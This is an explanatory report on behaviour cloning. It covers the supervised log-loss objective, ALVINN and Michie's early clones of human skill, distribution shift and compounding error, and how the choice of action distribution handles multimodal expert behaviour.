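# Behaviour cloning: supervised imitation of expert trajectories, from ALVINN and inverse reinforcement learning to the present

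## What behaviour cloning is

Behaviour cloning trains a model to act by copying an expert. Someone records what the expert could observe and what the expert did at each moment. Training then adjusts the model to give high probability to the expert's actions in the situations where the expert took them. This is supervised learning, in which a model learns from inputs paired with correct answers. Here the input is the situation and the answer is the expert's action. The method needs no score of how well a run went, and it needs nothing more from the expert once the recordings exist. It is one form of imitation learning, a family of methods that all learn from an expert's behaviour but use it in different ways.

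People usually copy an expert because many tasks, such as driving, are easier to show than to specify. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the example of robotic grasping, where a person can demonstrate a good grasp in seconds, but a numerical score that rewards all good grasps and no bad ones is hard to write.

### The terms, in one example

Suppose a car must learn to keep its lane on a motorway and leave at the exit its passenger wants. The training data are recordings of one person's driving over many trips. Each recording includes the exit the driver was heading for, along with camera images, speed, steering and pedals stored many times a second.

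The *state* is the full condition of the car and its surroundings at one moment. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the smallest set of variables that, together with future control inputs, determines how the system will evolve, regardless of its past. Here the state includes the position, heading and speed of the car and of nearby vehicles. An *observation* is what the sensors capture of the state, which is usually incomplete. For example, a camera image may show the lane markings but not the motorcycle behind the lorry. An *action* is what the controller does at one step, here setting the steering angle, throttle and brake.

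A *policy* is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives a probability to each action in a situation. The standard symbol is π, or π_θ to show that the rule depends on the network's adjustable parameters, θ. A *trajectory* is the sequence of observations and actions recorded in one run. An expert's trajectory is a *demonstration*, and a run in which the learned policy chooses the actions is a *rollout*. The number of steps in a run is its *horizon*, H, which can be large even for a short run. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a policy that sets throttle, brake and steering 20 times a second in a driving simulator, so one minute of driving has a horizon of 1,200.

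A *reward* is a number that grades each step, for instance one point for every step inside the lane and a large deduction for missing the exit. Behaviour cloning does not use rewards in training, but researchers still need them to define what it means for a clone to do as well as its expert. Foster and colleagues write J(π) for the average total reward that a policy π collects over a run, and judge a clone π̂ of an expert π* by the shortfall J(π*) − J(π̂). They allow the expert to be any policy, good or bad, and a faithful clone will copy its faults, such as a driver's habit of braking late.

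A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a horizon of H steps, a reward for each state and action, and a rule giving the probability of each next state. A run starts in some state. At each step, the policy picks an action, a reward follows, and the next state is drawn according to the rule. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

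The car's cameras don't record its full state, so we use the *partially observed* form of the model, which adds a rule for which observation each state produces and gives the policy only the observations. The policy needs several images in a row to tell how fast the gap to the car in front is closing, so its input is a *history* h, the observations and actions up to the present step, or some recent part of them. Kieto's policy uses the last five frames, which cover a quarter of a second, and leaves out past controls. *Training-free Behavior Cloning* (2026), which also distinguishes hidden state, observation and expert command, states the assumption that the history is enough to identify what the expert does next. If the driver moved over because of a siren that no microphone recorded, the policy can at best learn how often drivers move over in such traffic.

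Shortly before an exit, the same history can precede two correct actions, staying on and turning off, and the choice depends on where the driver intends to go. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, dealt with this problem at junctions by storing a command such as "turn right at the next intersection" alongside each observation and action. The motorway car likewise gets an additional input, a *goal* g, which is the exit it should take.

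### The objective in one line

The demonstrations now come down to a long list of triples, each holding a history, a goal and the action the expert took. Behaviour cloning chooses θ by solving

$$\hat{\theta} \;=\; \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log \pi_{\theta}(a_i \mid h_i, g_i),$$

where N is the number of triples. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, give the same objective, written as an expectation over the demonstrations. In words: find the parameters for which the policy, told what had happened so far and what the goal was, gives the expert's actual actions the highest probability, counting each recorded moment by minus the logarithm of that probability and averaging over all of them.

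The quantity being averaged is the *log loss*. Suppose that at one recorded moment the driver steered slightly right and the policy gave that action a probability of 0.8. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.22. At another moment the driver braked, and the policy had given braking a probability of only 0.05, so the loss is about 3.0. The average of the two is about 1.6, nearly all of it from the second. A policy that gave every recorded action a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, a probability density replaces the probability. A policy that outputs a single action without probabilities, as in Kieto's car, needs a different loss, generally one that grows with the distance between its action and the expert's.

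No reward appears in the formula, so a mistake counts the same beside a crash barrier as on an empty road. Each recorded moment also carries the same weight, which matters when some manoeuvres are rare in the data. Kieto set quotas to make the recordings cover left turns, right turns and straight driving at each junction. Yet 89% of the moments were still straight driving, because even a recording of a turn consists mostly of the approach and the road afterwards. Throughout training, the policy's error on right turns stayed at about twice its error on straight road. The problem is worse for the motorway car, which must take its exit to reach the destination but spends only a few seconds of an hour's drive doing so.

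### From recordings to a driving car

Gammelli and colleagues describe the procedure in four steps: collect demonstrations, define a model, define a loss, and minimise the loss. The steps below apply this procedure to the car and add data preparation, a check and deployment.

1. Record the driver. At every step, store the sensor readings, the driver's action and the intended exit, with the clocks of the different sensors matched. Kieto's software dropped frames in which camera and laser scanner were out of step.
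2. Cut the recordings into triples of history, goal and action. Kieto obtained 236,882 five-frame windows from 448 recordings, about 3.3 hours of driving in all.
3. Choose the policy's form: which inputs it takes, what network processes them, and how it expresses an action. A network with too little capacity cannot represent what the driver does, and one with too much may memorise the recordings. Kieto's has about 1.36 million parameters, which is small.
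4. Choose the loss and minimise it over the triples by gradient descent, a long series of small changes to θ, each of which should lower the average.
5. Measure the loss on triples kept out of training. Kieto held back the last 30% of each recording, separately for each direction of travel.
6. Deploy the policy. At each step, add the newest observation to the history, feed history and goal to the network, carry out the action it selects, and repeat. The parameters stay fixed, and nobody supplies a reward or a correction.

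### Neighbouring methods

Three other approaches address similar problems. Reinforcement learning trains a policy from reward, raising the probability of actions that lead to higher total reward. In interactive imitation, the expert keeps telling the learner what to do while it practises. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, usually in order to train a policy on it. Shao (2025) points out in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* that training on the inferred reward normally requires the learner to try actions in the environment, whereas a clone can be trained without doing so.

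The distinction between behaviour cloning and interactive imitation matters most for theoretical guarantees, and Foster and colleagues define it precisely. In *offline* imitation, the learner receives a fixed set of expert trajectories. Behaviour cloning is the dominant method of this type. In *online* or *interactive* imitation, the learner runs its current policy for an episode, and the expert labels every state along the way with the action the expert would have taken there. For the car, a person in the passenger seat would let it drift towards the hard shoulder and note, twenty times a second, how the wheel should have turned. The best-known algorithm of this kind is DAgger. It supplies examples of getting out of trouble, which recordings of a competent driver tend to lack, but it requires an expert who stays available and a setting where the learner's mistakes do no harm. Foster and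 colleagues cite cost and infeasibility as reasons why offline imitation still dominates in practice.

"Online" is also used in reinforcement learning to mean that the learner interacts with the environment, with or without an expert present.

### Acting changes the next input

Classical supervised learning explicitly assumes that predictions do not affect the world (Bagnell, 2015). For example, a program that labels photographs can get one wrong without any effect on the next. A driving policy violates this assumption at every step. If the clone steers slightly too far left, the next camera image comes from a point nearer the line, and the clone must base its next decision on that image. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that most guarantees about learning assume inputs drawn independently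 from one fixed distribution, which is not the case when a policy influences its own future inputs.

The expert's driving therefore produces one distribution of situations, and the clone's driving produces another. Training lowers the loss on the expert's distribution, and the check on held-out recordings (step 5 above) measures the loss on that same distribution, but the rollout takes place on the clone's. The two would coincide if the clone gave exactly the expert's probabilities in every situation the expert meets. A real clone sometimes departs from the expert, which can put the car somewhere the driver never was, such as halfway across the line and pointing at the barrier, where the recordings hold no example of what to do. The difference between the two distributions is called *distribution shift*, and the process by which one mistake leads to unfamiliar situations and so to further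 mistakes is called *compounding error*.

This is why Kieto does not treat a good offline score as evidence of driving ability. On held-out moments, the released policy's steering differed from the expert's by about 0.013 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. That is a close fit, but it was measured only in situations that the expert's own driving had led to.

A policy differs from ordinary supervised models because its outputs affect its later inputs. Gammelli and colleagues list other differences, such as a human expert whose body a robot cannot match, or the expense of collecting demonstrations. Similar difficulties occur in ordinary supervised learning, where a system that reads medical scans can also have expensive labels and training data that do not fit its eventual use.

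### Where it is in use

In robotics, behaviour cloning teaches skills that engineers would struggle to write out by hand, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example from Gao and colleagues. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a planner works out what a robot should do and can call on camera-guided skills learned from demonstrations. Cloning is often the first of several training stages. Gao and colleagues describe π0, a robot model that learns first from varied recordings of many robots and then from a smaller, curated set for the task at hand, with a specialised loss instead of the log loss. Reinforcement learning can follow cloning. In HIL-SERL, which they also cover, a robot began with 20 to 30 demonstrations and then practised for reward while people stepped in to correct it. Mean success reached 100%, compared with 49.7% for the imitation baseline.

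Driving research still relies on the same method. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) observes that sensors and networks have become richer since the first systems that steered from camera images, but the supervised formulation has not changed. Kieto's policy drove alone on the road in simulation for hours without a collision. This evidence is limited because Kieto watched the runs but did not score them, the expert was mostly the simulator's autopilot, and the policy received lane positions from the simulator's own map. Behaviour cloning is also used to simulate traffic. *Flow-ERD* (2026) describes training a model on logged traffic to predict how road users will move next. In the simulator, the model has to continue from its own earlier predictions.

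Supervised fine-tuning, the further training of a language model on example responses, is behaviour cloning. The history is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the expert is a person or a stronger model whose responses serve as demonstrations. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) applies this method to agents that operate websites, with another model as the teacher. The loss is the log loss above, averaged over the tokens of each response, which by default include the teacher's written reasoning as well as the clicks and keystrokes. Every token has equal weight, so a filler word in the reasoning counts as much as a token of the action. Once deployed, the agent continues from its own text and the pages its own clicks have opened.

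## ALVINN and the first clones of human skill

Two groups developed behaviour cloning in different ways around 1990. At Carnegie Mellon University, Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network to steer a van. Donald Michie, of the University of Edinburgh, and several colleagues turned recordings of people operating a machine into rules that could operate it in their place. The term "behaviour cloning" comes from Michie's work.

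### ALVINN in 1988

ALVINN stands for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network. The vehicle was the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van with a video camera, a laser range finder and onboard computers. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) described a network with 1,217 inputs. A camera image of 30 by 32 pixels supplied 960 of them, using only the blue band, where road and roadside contrasted most. The range finder supplied another 256, in a grid of 8 by 32, each showing how near the closest object was in one direction. The last input was a feedback unit showing whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. Early in training, Pomerleau set this unit at random so that the network could not just copy it to the output. All the inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 46 outputs. The network had roughly 37,000 adjustable weights, compared with 1.36 million in Kieto's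 small network.

One output carried the road's relative brightness forward to the next step. The other 45 formed a row of possible curvatures, from sharp left through straight ahead to sharp right. The training target was a "hill" of activation along this row, with 1.00 at the correct unit, 0.89 at its two neighbours, then 0.61, 0.32 and 0.10, and zero everywhere else. On the road, the van followed the curvature of the most active unit. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau later explained that a hill is easier to learn than a single active unit because slightly different views of the road have slightly different target hills. With a single active unit, that unit would have to switch off and its neighbour switch on in response to a tiny change in the image.

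The 1988 network learned from calculated steering targets rather than a human driver's steering, although it is often cited as the start of behaviour cloning. Pomerleau expected real road images to be hard to collect in enough variety, and any change in the camera's angle would have meant collecting them all again, so he used a program that drew artificial roads. The target for each image was the curvature that would bring the van to the centre of the road 7 metres ahead, calculated from the road's known position. The training set contained 1,200 separate snapshots rather than trajectories, with the van at various positions and angles, under various lighting and with realistic noise.

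After 40 passes through the snapshots, the network output a curvature within two units of the correct one on about 90% of new simulated images. It then drove the Navlab along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in autumn sunshine, at half a metre per second, well below walking pace. Another Carnegie Mellon group had recently driven the same course with similar accuracy at one metre per second, using hand-designed image processing. Part of the speed difference came from hardware, because that group's program ran on the Warp, a fast parallel computer, and ALVINN ran on an ordinary Sun workstation. Pomerleau reported no count of errors or interventions, and wanted more extensive tests before drawing firm conclusions.

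Pomerleau was more impressed by the development time. Half an hour of training, not counting the work of building the road generator, had produced a fairly successful road follower, while the hand-designed systems had taken many months of tuning to reach a similar level. The network had also learned which image features to use. When all the training roads had the same width, its hidden units became filters for whole roads in particular positions. When the widths varied, a typical unit responded to one edge of the road. In Pomerleau's words, "the data, not the programmer, determines the salient image features". The range finder mattered little, since driving did not noticeably worsen when he replaced its image with a constant one that showed no obstacles. Forks were an unsolved problem, because the network could favour both branches and steer back and forth between them.

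Pomerleau already planned to train on real images while a person drove, but he foresaw that a network shown only accurate driving would not learn how to return to the centre of the road after a mistake. The simulated snapshots had avoided this problem because the generator could put the van anywhere on the road and compute the way back. At this stage Pomerleau suggested starting the network on simulated images and moving to real ones afterwards.

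### Learning from a driver in five minutes

By 1991 Pomerleau had stopped using the simulator. Generating the 1,200 scenes took about six hours of computing, and training took another 45 minutes. The artificial roads also differed from real ones in ways that affected the driving. For example, a network trained on gentle bends handled a sharp one poorly. Simulating roads with several lanes would have required a far more complex generator.

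The replacement was training "on the fly", in which a person drives while the network receives the current camera image as its input and the person's current steering direction as its target. This version of ALVINN did clone a human driver, although it learned during the drive rather than afterwards from recordings.

The network itself became much smaller. It now had a single image of 30 by 32 pixels as input, 5 hidden units and 30 steering outputs, or about 5,000 weights. Experience on the road had convinced Pomerleau that the second sensor and the feedback unit were redundant. The target was still a hill, now given by

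$$x_i = e^{-d_i^2/10},$$

where x_i is the desired activation of unit i and d_i is its distance, counted in units, from the correct steering direction. That direction could fall between two units. To steer, the program took the centre of mass of the hill around the most active unit, which allowed finer corrections than 30 fixed directions would.

Two problems remained. The driver kept to the middle of the road, so the training data had no examples of steering back to it. On long straight stretches, the network would also train on many nearly identical images in a row, learn to steer straight ahead, and forget what it had learned about bends.

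Pomerleau addressed the first problem by creating the missing situations artificially. Software shifted each camera image sideways to show what the camera would have seen from a different position on the road. It made seven versions to the left and seven to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres, so the furthest showed the van 1.75 metres off the driver's line. With the original image, this gave 15 training examples for each moment of driving. To keep the perspective correct, the software moved pixels near the bottom of the image, which show the road close to the van, further than those near the top.

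The 14 new images also needed new steering labels, because the driver's steering was right only for the van's actual position. In a companion paper, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau assumes that the driver is steering towards a point a fixed distance ahead, and labels each new image with the steering that would bring the displaced van to that same point.

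A small example shows the size of the correction. Suppose the fixed distance is 7 metres and the driver is going straight along a straight road. In the image that puts the van 1 metre too far to the right, the driver's target point lies 7 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left. A circular arc that starts in the van's present direction and passes through a point L metres ahead and y metres to the side has curvature

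$$\kappa = \frac{2y}{L^2 + y^2}.$$

Here the curvature is 2/50, or 0.04 per metre, a left turn with a radius of 25 metres. For the image shifted by 0.25 metres, the turn is gentler, with a radius of about 98 metres.

Only one label in fifteen recorded what the driver did. The other fourteen came from a steering rule applied to the driver's choice, so if the driver had a particular way of recovering from a drift, the network was not trained on it. DAgger, the interactive method described earlier, would have had the driver label such situations. Pomerleau could do without that because the error he cared about, the van's displacement from its line, is a single number. The camera's position above the ground was known, and the way back follows from geometry. It is much less clear how to generate the view from a robot hand that has half dropped a cup, or how to compute what the hand should do next.

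To handle repetitive images, Pomerleau kept a buffer of 200 training examples, in which each new set of 15 replaced 15 old ones. Ten of those removed were the examples on which the network currently had the lowest error, which kept images of straight road from displacing those of bends. The other five were chosen at random. Without this random removal, the buffer would gradually have filled with the driver's occasional mistakes, because the network could not fit them and their error stayed high. The companion paper describes a slightly different method, in which the software shifted images by random amounts of up to 1.25 metres and rotated them by up to 6 degrees, and each new example replaced an old one with a similar steering direction.

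After each exchange, the network made one training pass over the 200 examples, and then the camera supplied the next image. The network needed about 50 rounds, and so about 50 camera images. This took about five minutes, during which the person drove a little over 500 metres at about 4 miles per hour.

Networks trained in this way, each for one kind of road, drove on a single-lane dirt road, a paved bicycle path, a two-lane suburban street and a two-lane highway with painted lines. They drove for up to half a mile at a time, until the road ended or they reached a difficult intersection, and they handled stretches of road and weather that had not come up in training. Their top speed was 20 miles per hour, the Navlab's maximum and more than twice what any other sensor-based system had reached with it. Other networks used laser images instead of video and followed roads in total darkness. A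 hand-coded German system built by Ernst Dickmanns reached 60 miles per hour, but it was specialised for the autobahn. As in 1988, Pomerleau reported where the networks drove and how fast, but not how often they failed.

Pomerleau described in detail how one network failed. It had learned to drive on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along the right side. It drove well in that direction, but on the way back it swerved from one side of the road to the other. When Pomerleau examined the hidden units, he found that they detected the road only weakly and relied heavily on the ditch, which was now on the left. Shifting the training images could not have prevented this, because the ditch is on the right in every shifted copy too. The network had matched the driver's steering by using a feature that happened to be correlated with it on that trip. Pomerleau recommended more varied training,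 although he also found it more efficient to train separate networks for different kinds of road than one network for all.

### Pole balancing and the name

Pomerleau wrote of imitating a driver. The word "cloning" came instead from research on a much simpler task, balancing a pole hinged to the top of a small cart. At regular intervals, the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling and the cart from running off its track. People can learn to do this, but the actions come too fast for them to explain how they choose.

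Michie (1995), in *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, traced the first success in cloning human skill to his work with R. A. Chambers in 1969, almost twenty years before ALVINN. Their pole-balancing program, BOXES, sorted the possible situations into a limited number of boxes and recorded what the person did in each. When it took over, it always made the push that the person had made more often in the current box. Chambers and Michie argued that the program could outperform its trainer because the human's errors are "averaged out". If a person pushes the right way eight times out of ten in some situation, the program will push the right way every time, which matters in a task where one wrong push can drop the pole.

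Whether a clone repeats the person's mistakes depends on how it picks its actions. A policy trained with log loss would learn, for example, that the person pushes one way with probability 0.8 and the other way with probability 0.2. If it drew its pushes at random with those probabilities, it would repeat the person's mistakes as often as the person made them.

In *Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja*, a short survey in Slovenian, Urbančič and Bratko (1995) credit Michie with both the method and the name "behavioural cloning". They cite a 1990 chapter on pole balancing by Michie, Michael Bain and Jean Hayes-Michie, and a later one by Michie alone. The 1990 chapter is titled "Cognitive models from subcognitive skills"; a subcognitive skill is one that people can perform but not put into words. Urbančič and Bratko set the problem up much as researchers do today. A recording is a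 series of state-action pairs, and a learning program looks for a function f such that Action = f(State). They also allow for a delay between state and action, because an operator needs time to react.

Like Pomerleau, they wanted a clone that did the job well, but they also wanted people to be able to read it and see what the operator was really doing. The field therefore favoured decision trees, which are nested if-then questions about the state with an action at the end of each branch.

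### Learning to Fly

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Learning to Fly* (1992), in which Claude Sammut, Michie and two colleagues cloned the skill of people flying a simulated Cessna. Bain and Sammut recounted it at length in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (1995).

Three people each flew the same plan 30 times. It had seven stages:

1. Take off and climb to 2,000 feet.
2. Hold that height until the aircraft is 32,000 feet away from where it began.
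3. Turn right to a compass heading of about 330 degrees.
4. At a north–south distance of 42,000 feet, turn left, back towards the runway.
5. Line up with the runway.
6. Descend, keeping in line.
7. Land.

Whenever a pilot changed a control, the simulator logged the new setting and the state of the aircraft, including its altitude, airspeed, heading and angle. A flight could produce up to 1,000 such events, and the 90 flights produced about 90,000. The experimenters had to guess which state the pilot had been reacting to. Bain and Sammut explain that a response to a sudden event takes at least a second, and that pilots often prepare an action before it is needed. The logging program therefore paired each action with the state from a fixed time earlier.

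The experimenters did not pool the pilots' data, because people fly the same plan in different ways. One pilot may hold altitude with the throttle, for instance, and another with small movements of the elevator, the control surface that tips the nose up or down. For each stage of the flight, a program called C4.5 built separate decision trees for the elevator, rollers (which bank the aircraft), thrust and flaps, giving 28 trees per pilot. One pilot's elevator tree for take-off pulls back hard if the aircraft is moving and its nose is no more than 4 degrees above the horizon, and otherwise keeps the elevator level. Because the controls responded with a delay, the nose usually ended up at about 11 degrees, close to what the pilot had done.

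Trees for different controls could also work together without any link between them. In the left turn, a simplified tree for the rollers banked the aircraft until it had tilted by more than 8 degrees. The elevator's tree pulled back in response, and pulled harder as the tilt grew. Together they produced a coordinated turn, although each tree used only the state of the aircraft as input.

The clones flew the whole plan, from take-off to landing, but with considerable help from the experimenters. Hand-written code determined which stage the flight had reached and switched to the trees for that stage. The experimenters also pruned each tree until it could no longer control the aircraft in the simulator, then used the smallest version that could.

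In some cases the clones flew more smoothly than their pilots. The logs contained the pilots' slips and the corrections that followed, and pruning the decision trees seems to have removed much of this. Michie and his colleagues had seen the same thing in pole balancing and called it the "clean-up effect".

### How robust the clones were

By the mid-1990s, researchers had built clones for four tasks: balancing the pole, flying the simulator, scheduling telephone lines and operating a container crane. Michie reported the conclusions Urbančič and Bratko drew from all four. Each task had produced at least one successful clone and at least one that did better than the person it copied. The best clones always came from the recordings of a single person. But the method did not reliably produce a good clone from a given set of recordings, and a clone that worked could fail when the task changed slightly.

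In the flying and crane tasks, Urbančič and Bratko found that even a small change in the starting state could cause the clones serious trouble. They attributed this partly to recordings that covered too little of the range of possible situations, a gap Pomerleau had filled with shifted images. They thought it mattered more that the clones only reacted to the current state, with no representation of the operator's goals or of what causes what. Bain and Sammut also called the early clones brittle, and proposed learning goals separately from the actions that achieve them.

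Michie's own example was a version of the pole-and-cart task in which a player scored mainly by moving the cart back and forth across the middle of the track. A decision tree trained on an expert's play kept the cart near the middle, as the expert did, and balanced the pole more steadily, but it scored badly. The expert's small errors, and the pushes that corrected them, had carried the cart across the middle, and the clone made too few errors for this to happen. The clean-up effect had helped the flying clones, but here it removed the movements that earned points, and the clone's training included no information about the goal of the game.

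For the flying clones, too, a complete flight from take-off to landing is weak evidence of how a clone will cope with a different start or a gust of wind. Rui Camacho, who had earlier worked with Michie on cloning pilots, tried to make clones more robust. His *Inducing Models of Human Control Skills* (1998) proposed a different model of how people control a machine, called "incremental correction", and reported a considerable gain in robustness. Camacho and Brazdil, in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, tested the model with several kinds of learned rule and again found the clones more robust than under other models, and also simpler.

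Stuart Russell posed and named the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms for it in 2000. By 1998 ALVINN was ten years old and behavioural cloning had had its name for several years, so neither can have descended from inverse reinforcement learning.

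## The likelihood objective and the choice of action distribution

Researchers judged early clones mainly by whether they could do the job. The log loss used today also has a basis in probability, since minimising it selects the policy that would have made the recorded runs most probable. The derivation shows what training fits and what it ignores, and that the form of a policy's output, such as a single number or a choice among classes, is an assumption about how the expert behaves.

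### From whole runs to single actions

Take one demonstration τ with goal g, consisting of observations and actions o₁, a₁, …, o_H, a_H. Let h_t be the history up to and including o_t. If the policy π_θ had been driving, the probability of exactly this run would have been

$$p_\theta(\tau \mid g) \;=\; \prod_{t=1}^{H} P(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\;\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, g).$$

Each step contributes two factors. The environment term P is the probability that the world produces the next observation, given everything before it. (For t = 1 it is just the probability of the first observation.) The policy term is the probability that the policy then takes the recorded action. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

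$$\log p_\theta(\tau \mid g) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} \log P(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \;+\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, g).$$

Because θ affects the driver but not the road, the first sum is constant and its gradient with respect to θ is zero. The parameters that make the demonstrations most probable are therefore those that maximise the second sum, totalled over all demonstrations. Negating this total and dividing it by the number of recorded moments gives the log loss from the start of the report.

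A clone can thus learn to drive without a model of tyre grip or other drivers, because the unknown environment terms drop out of the training problem. During a rollout, however, those terms determine what the clone's own actions lead to.

The derivation assumes that the expert acts on h and g alone. If the expert also reacted to something unrecorded, like the siren in the earlier example, a policy with the right action frequencies will not necessarily reproduce the expert's runs (Yu, 2026, *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*).

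### Which errors the loss punishes

With unlimited data, minimising log loss also minimises a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from p to q is the average of log(p/q) over draws from p. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, applied it to whole trajectories. The environment terms are the same for expert and learner, so they cancel in the ratio, leaving

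$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\pi^*} \,\|\, p_{\pi_\theta}\big) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{h_t \sim \pi^*}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid h_t, g)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, g)\big)\Big].$$

The subscript h_t ∼ π* means that the histories come from the expert's runs. At each history, the divergence equals the expected log loss minus the expert's *entropy*, which is the expected log loss of the expert's own policy. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) gives the same identity. The entropy does not depend on θ, so any change in θ that lowers the expected log loss lowers the divergence by the same amount. The entropy is also a lower bound on the expected log loss of any policy.

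The divergence is asymmetric, and its direction matters when the learner cannot match the expert exactly. Suppose an expert reaches a fork with a concrete divider between the branches, and goes left 60% of the time, right 40% of the time and never into the divider. A learner that goes left 54% of the time, right 36% and into the divider 10% has a divergence from the expert of −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. A second learner that always goes left has an infinite divergence, because it gives zero probability to going right, which the expert sometimes does. The first learner therefore has the lower expected log loss, even though it hits the divider 10% of the time and the second never does.

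Swapping expert and learner in the formula gives the *reverse* divergence, which reverses the ranking of the two learners. The learner that sometimes crashes gets an infinite penalty, and the one that always goes left gets −ln 0.6, about 0.51. Ke and colleagues argue that the reverse direction is often safer, since any one of the expert's ways of doing a task is usually enough. However, the reverse divergence averages over situations the learner reaches, so estimating it requires rollouts, which behaviour cloning doesn't collect. The choice of direction also matters less as policies become more flexible, because a policy that matches the expert exactly has zero divergence in both directions.

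### What the objective leaves out

The objective leaves out the consequences of actions as well as reward, since the loss on an action depends only on the probability the policy gave it. The loss is averaged over the expert's histories, so the policy's behaviour anywhere else has no effect on it. Two networks can have the same loss and still steer in opposite directions once the car is halfway across the line. Each network's behaviour there depends on how its architecture and training lead it to extrapolate from the data.

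Yu proves that even with unlimited demonstrations and perfect optimisation, minimising log loss recovers only how often the expert takes each action in the histories the expert visits. Two worlds can produce identical demonstrations but differ in what happens after an action the expert never takes. For example, if no driver ever pulls onto the hard shoulder, the recordings look the same whether it is firm or deep mud.

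Yu mainly criticises a newer type of robot model, which predicts a future image or video and then infers the matching action. If both are trained on the same demonstrations, the ideal version of such a model has exactly the same action probabilities as a direct clone. Predicting the future may make learning easier, but choosing better actions than the expert's requires predicting what would follow from each candidate action and comparing the results.

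### The fork with numbers

Call steering left −1 and steering right +1, with the divider at 0. As before, 60% of drivers go left and 40% go right, and the policy does not know where anyone is heading (the next section adds that input). Suppose the policy outputs a single number c and training minimises squared error. The expected loss is

$$0.6\,(c+1)^2 + 0.4\,(c-1)^2,$$

which is smallest at the average action, c = −0.2. The car hits the divider. The loss there is 0.96, compared with 1.6 for always steering left and 2.4 for always steering right, so squared error ranks a crash above anything a driver did.

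Now let the policy choose between two classes, left with probability p and right with probability 1 − p, and minimise log loss. The expected loss −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p) is smallest at p = 0.6, which matches the drivers' frequencies. The minimum is 0.673 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), which is the entropy of a 60/40 choice, so no further training can reduce it. A policy that went left with probability 0.9 would have a loss of 0.98 nats.

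Squared error is itself a log loss. For a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean μ_θ and a fixed standard deviation σ,

$$-\log \mathcal{N}(a;\, \mu_\theta, \sigma^2) \;=\; \frac{(a-\mu_\theta)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

With σ fixed, the last term is constant and the rest is squared error times a constant. Training with squared error therefore assumes that the expert's actions scatter around a single value, which is false when the expert might go either left or right. Ke and colleagues illustrate this failure of cloning with a racing driver who passes an obstacle on either side. A clone that uses a fixed-variance Gaussian drives into the obstacle.

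Letting the network learn σ as well does not help much. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.98, so about 38% of its samples fall between −0.5 and 0.5, a range that none of the demonstrated steering actions fall in.

Absolute error, another common loss, is minimised at the median rather than the mean. The median here is −1, so the car goes left, as in most of the demonstrations. With an even split, however, every value from −1 to 1 has the same expected loss, including those that steer the car into the divider.

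Robots constantly face such choices. An arm can often put its hand in the same place with its joints in quite different positions. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, note that averaging two such solutions can give a joint command that matches neither. Researchers call each separate cluster of valid actions a *mode*, and a distribution with several modes *multimodal*.

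A policy that represents both branches of a fork must still stay with one of them. ALVINN did not, which is why it oscillated at forks, as Pomerleau reported. Its steering units could hold two peaks of activation, and when the peaks were nearly equal, a small change in the image could move the maximum from one branch to the other. *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes "mode bouncing" in current robot policies, which can switch branches because they draw a new random sample at every decision. Predicting several actions at once, as an action chunk, reduces the switching.

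### Richer distributions

A *mixture* adds several Gaussians, each with its own weight, mean and spread. At the fork, two narrow Gaussians centred at −1 and +1, with weights 0.6 and 0.4, would be enough. The designer must choose the number of components in advance. Behavior Transformers, which Gao and colleagues describe, use a related method. They group the recorded actions into clusters, predict a cluster from the history, and then predict a continuous offset from that cluster's centre.

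A *latent-variable* policy takes an additional random input, whose value can change the action. During training, a second network sees the expert's action and encodes it in this input. Datres and colleagues calculated how much information the code must carry for the policy to reproduce the expert's modes without error. For the 60/40 fork, this is 0.673 nats, the same as the entropy. Training usually also includes a penalty that keeps the code close to a fixed distribution, so that the policy can work without seeing the expert's action. If this penalty is too strong, the code loses the information and the modes merge. ACT, a widely used latent-variable policy, sets the additional input to its average value when the robot runs, so it no longer samples among modes.

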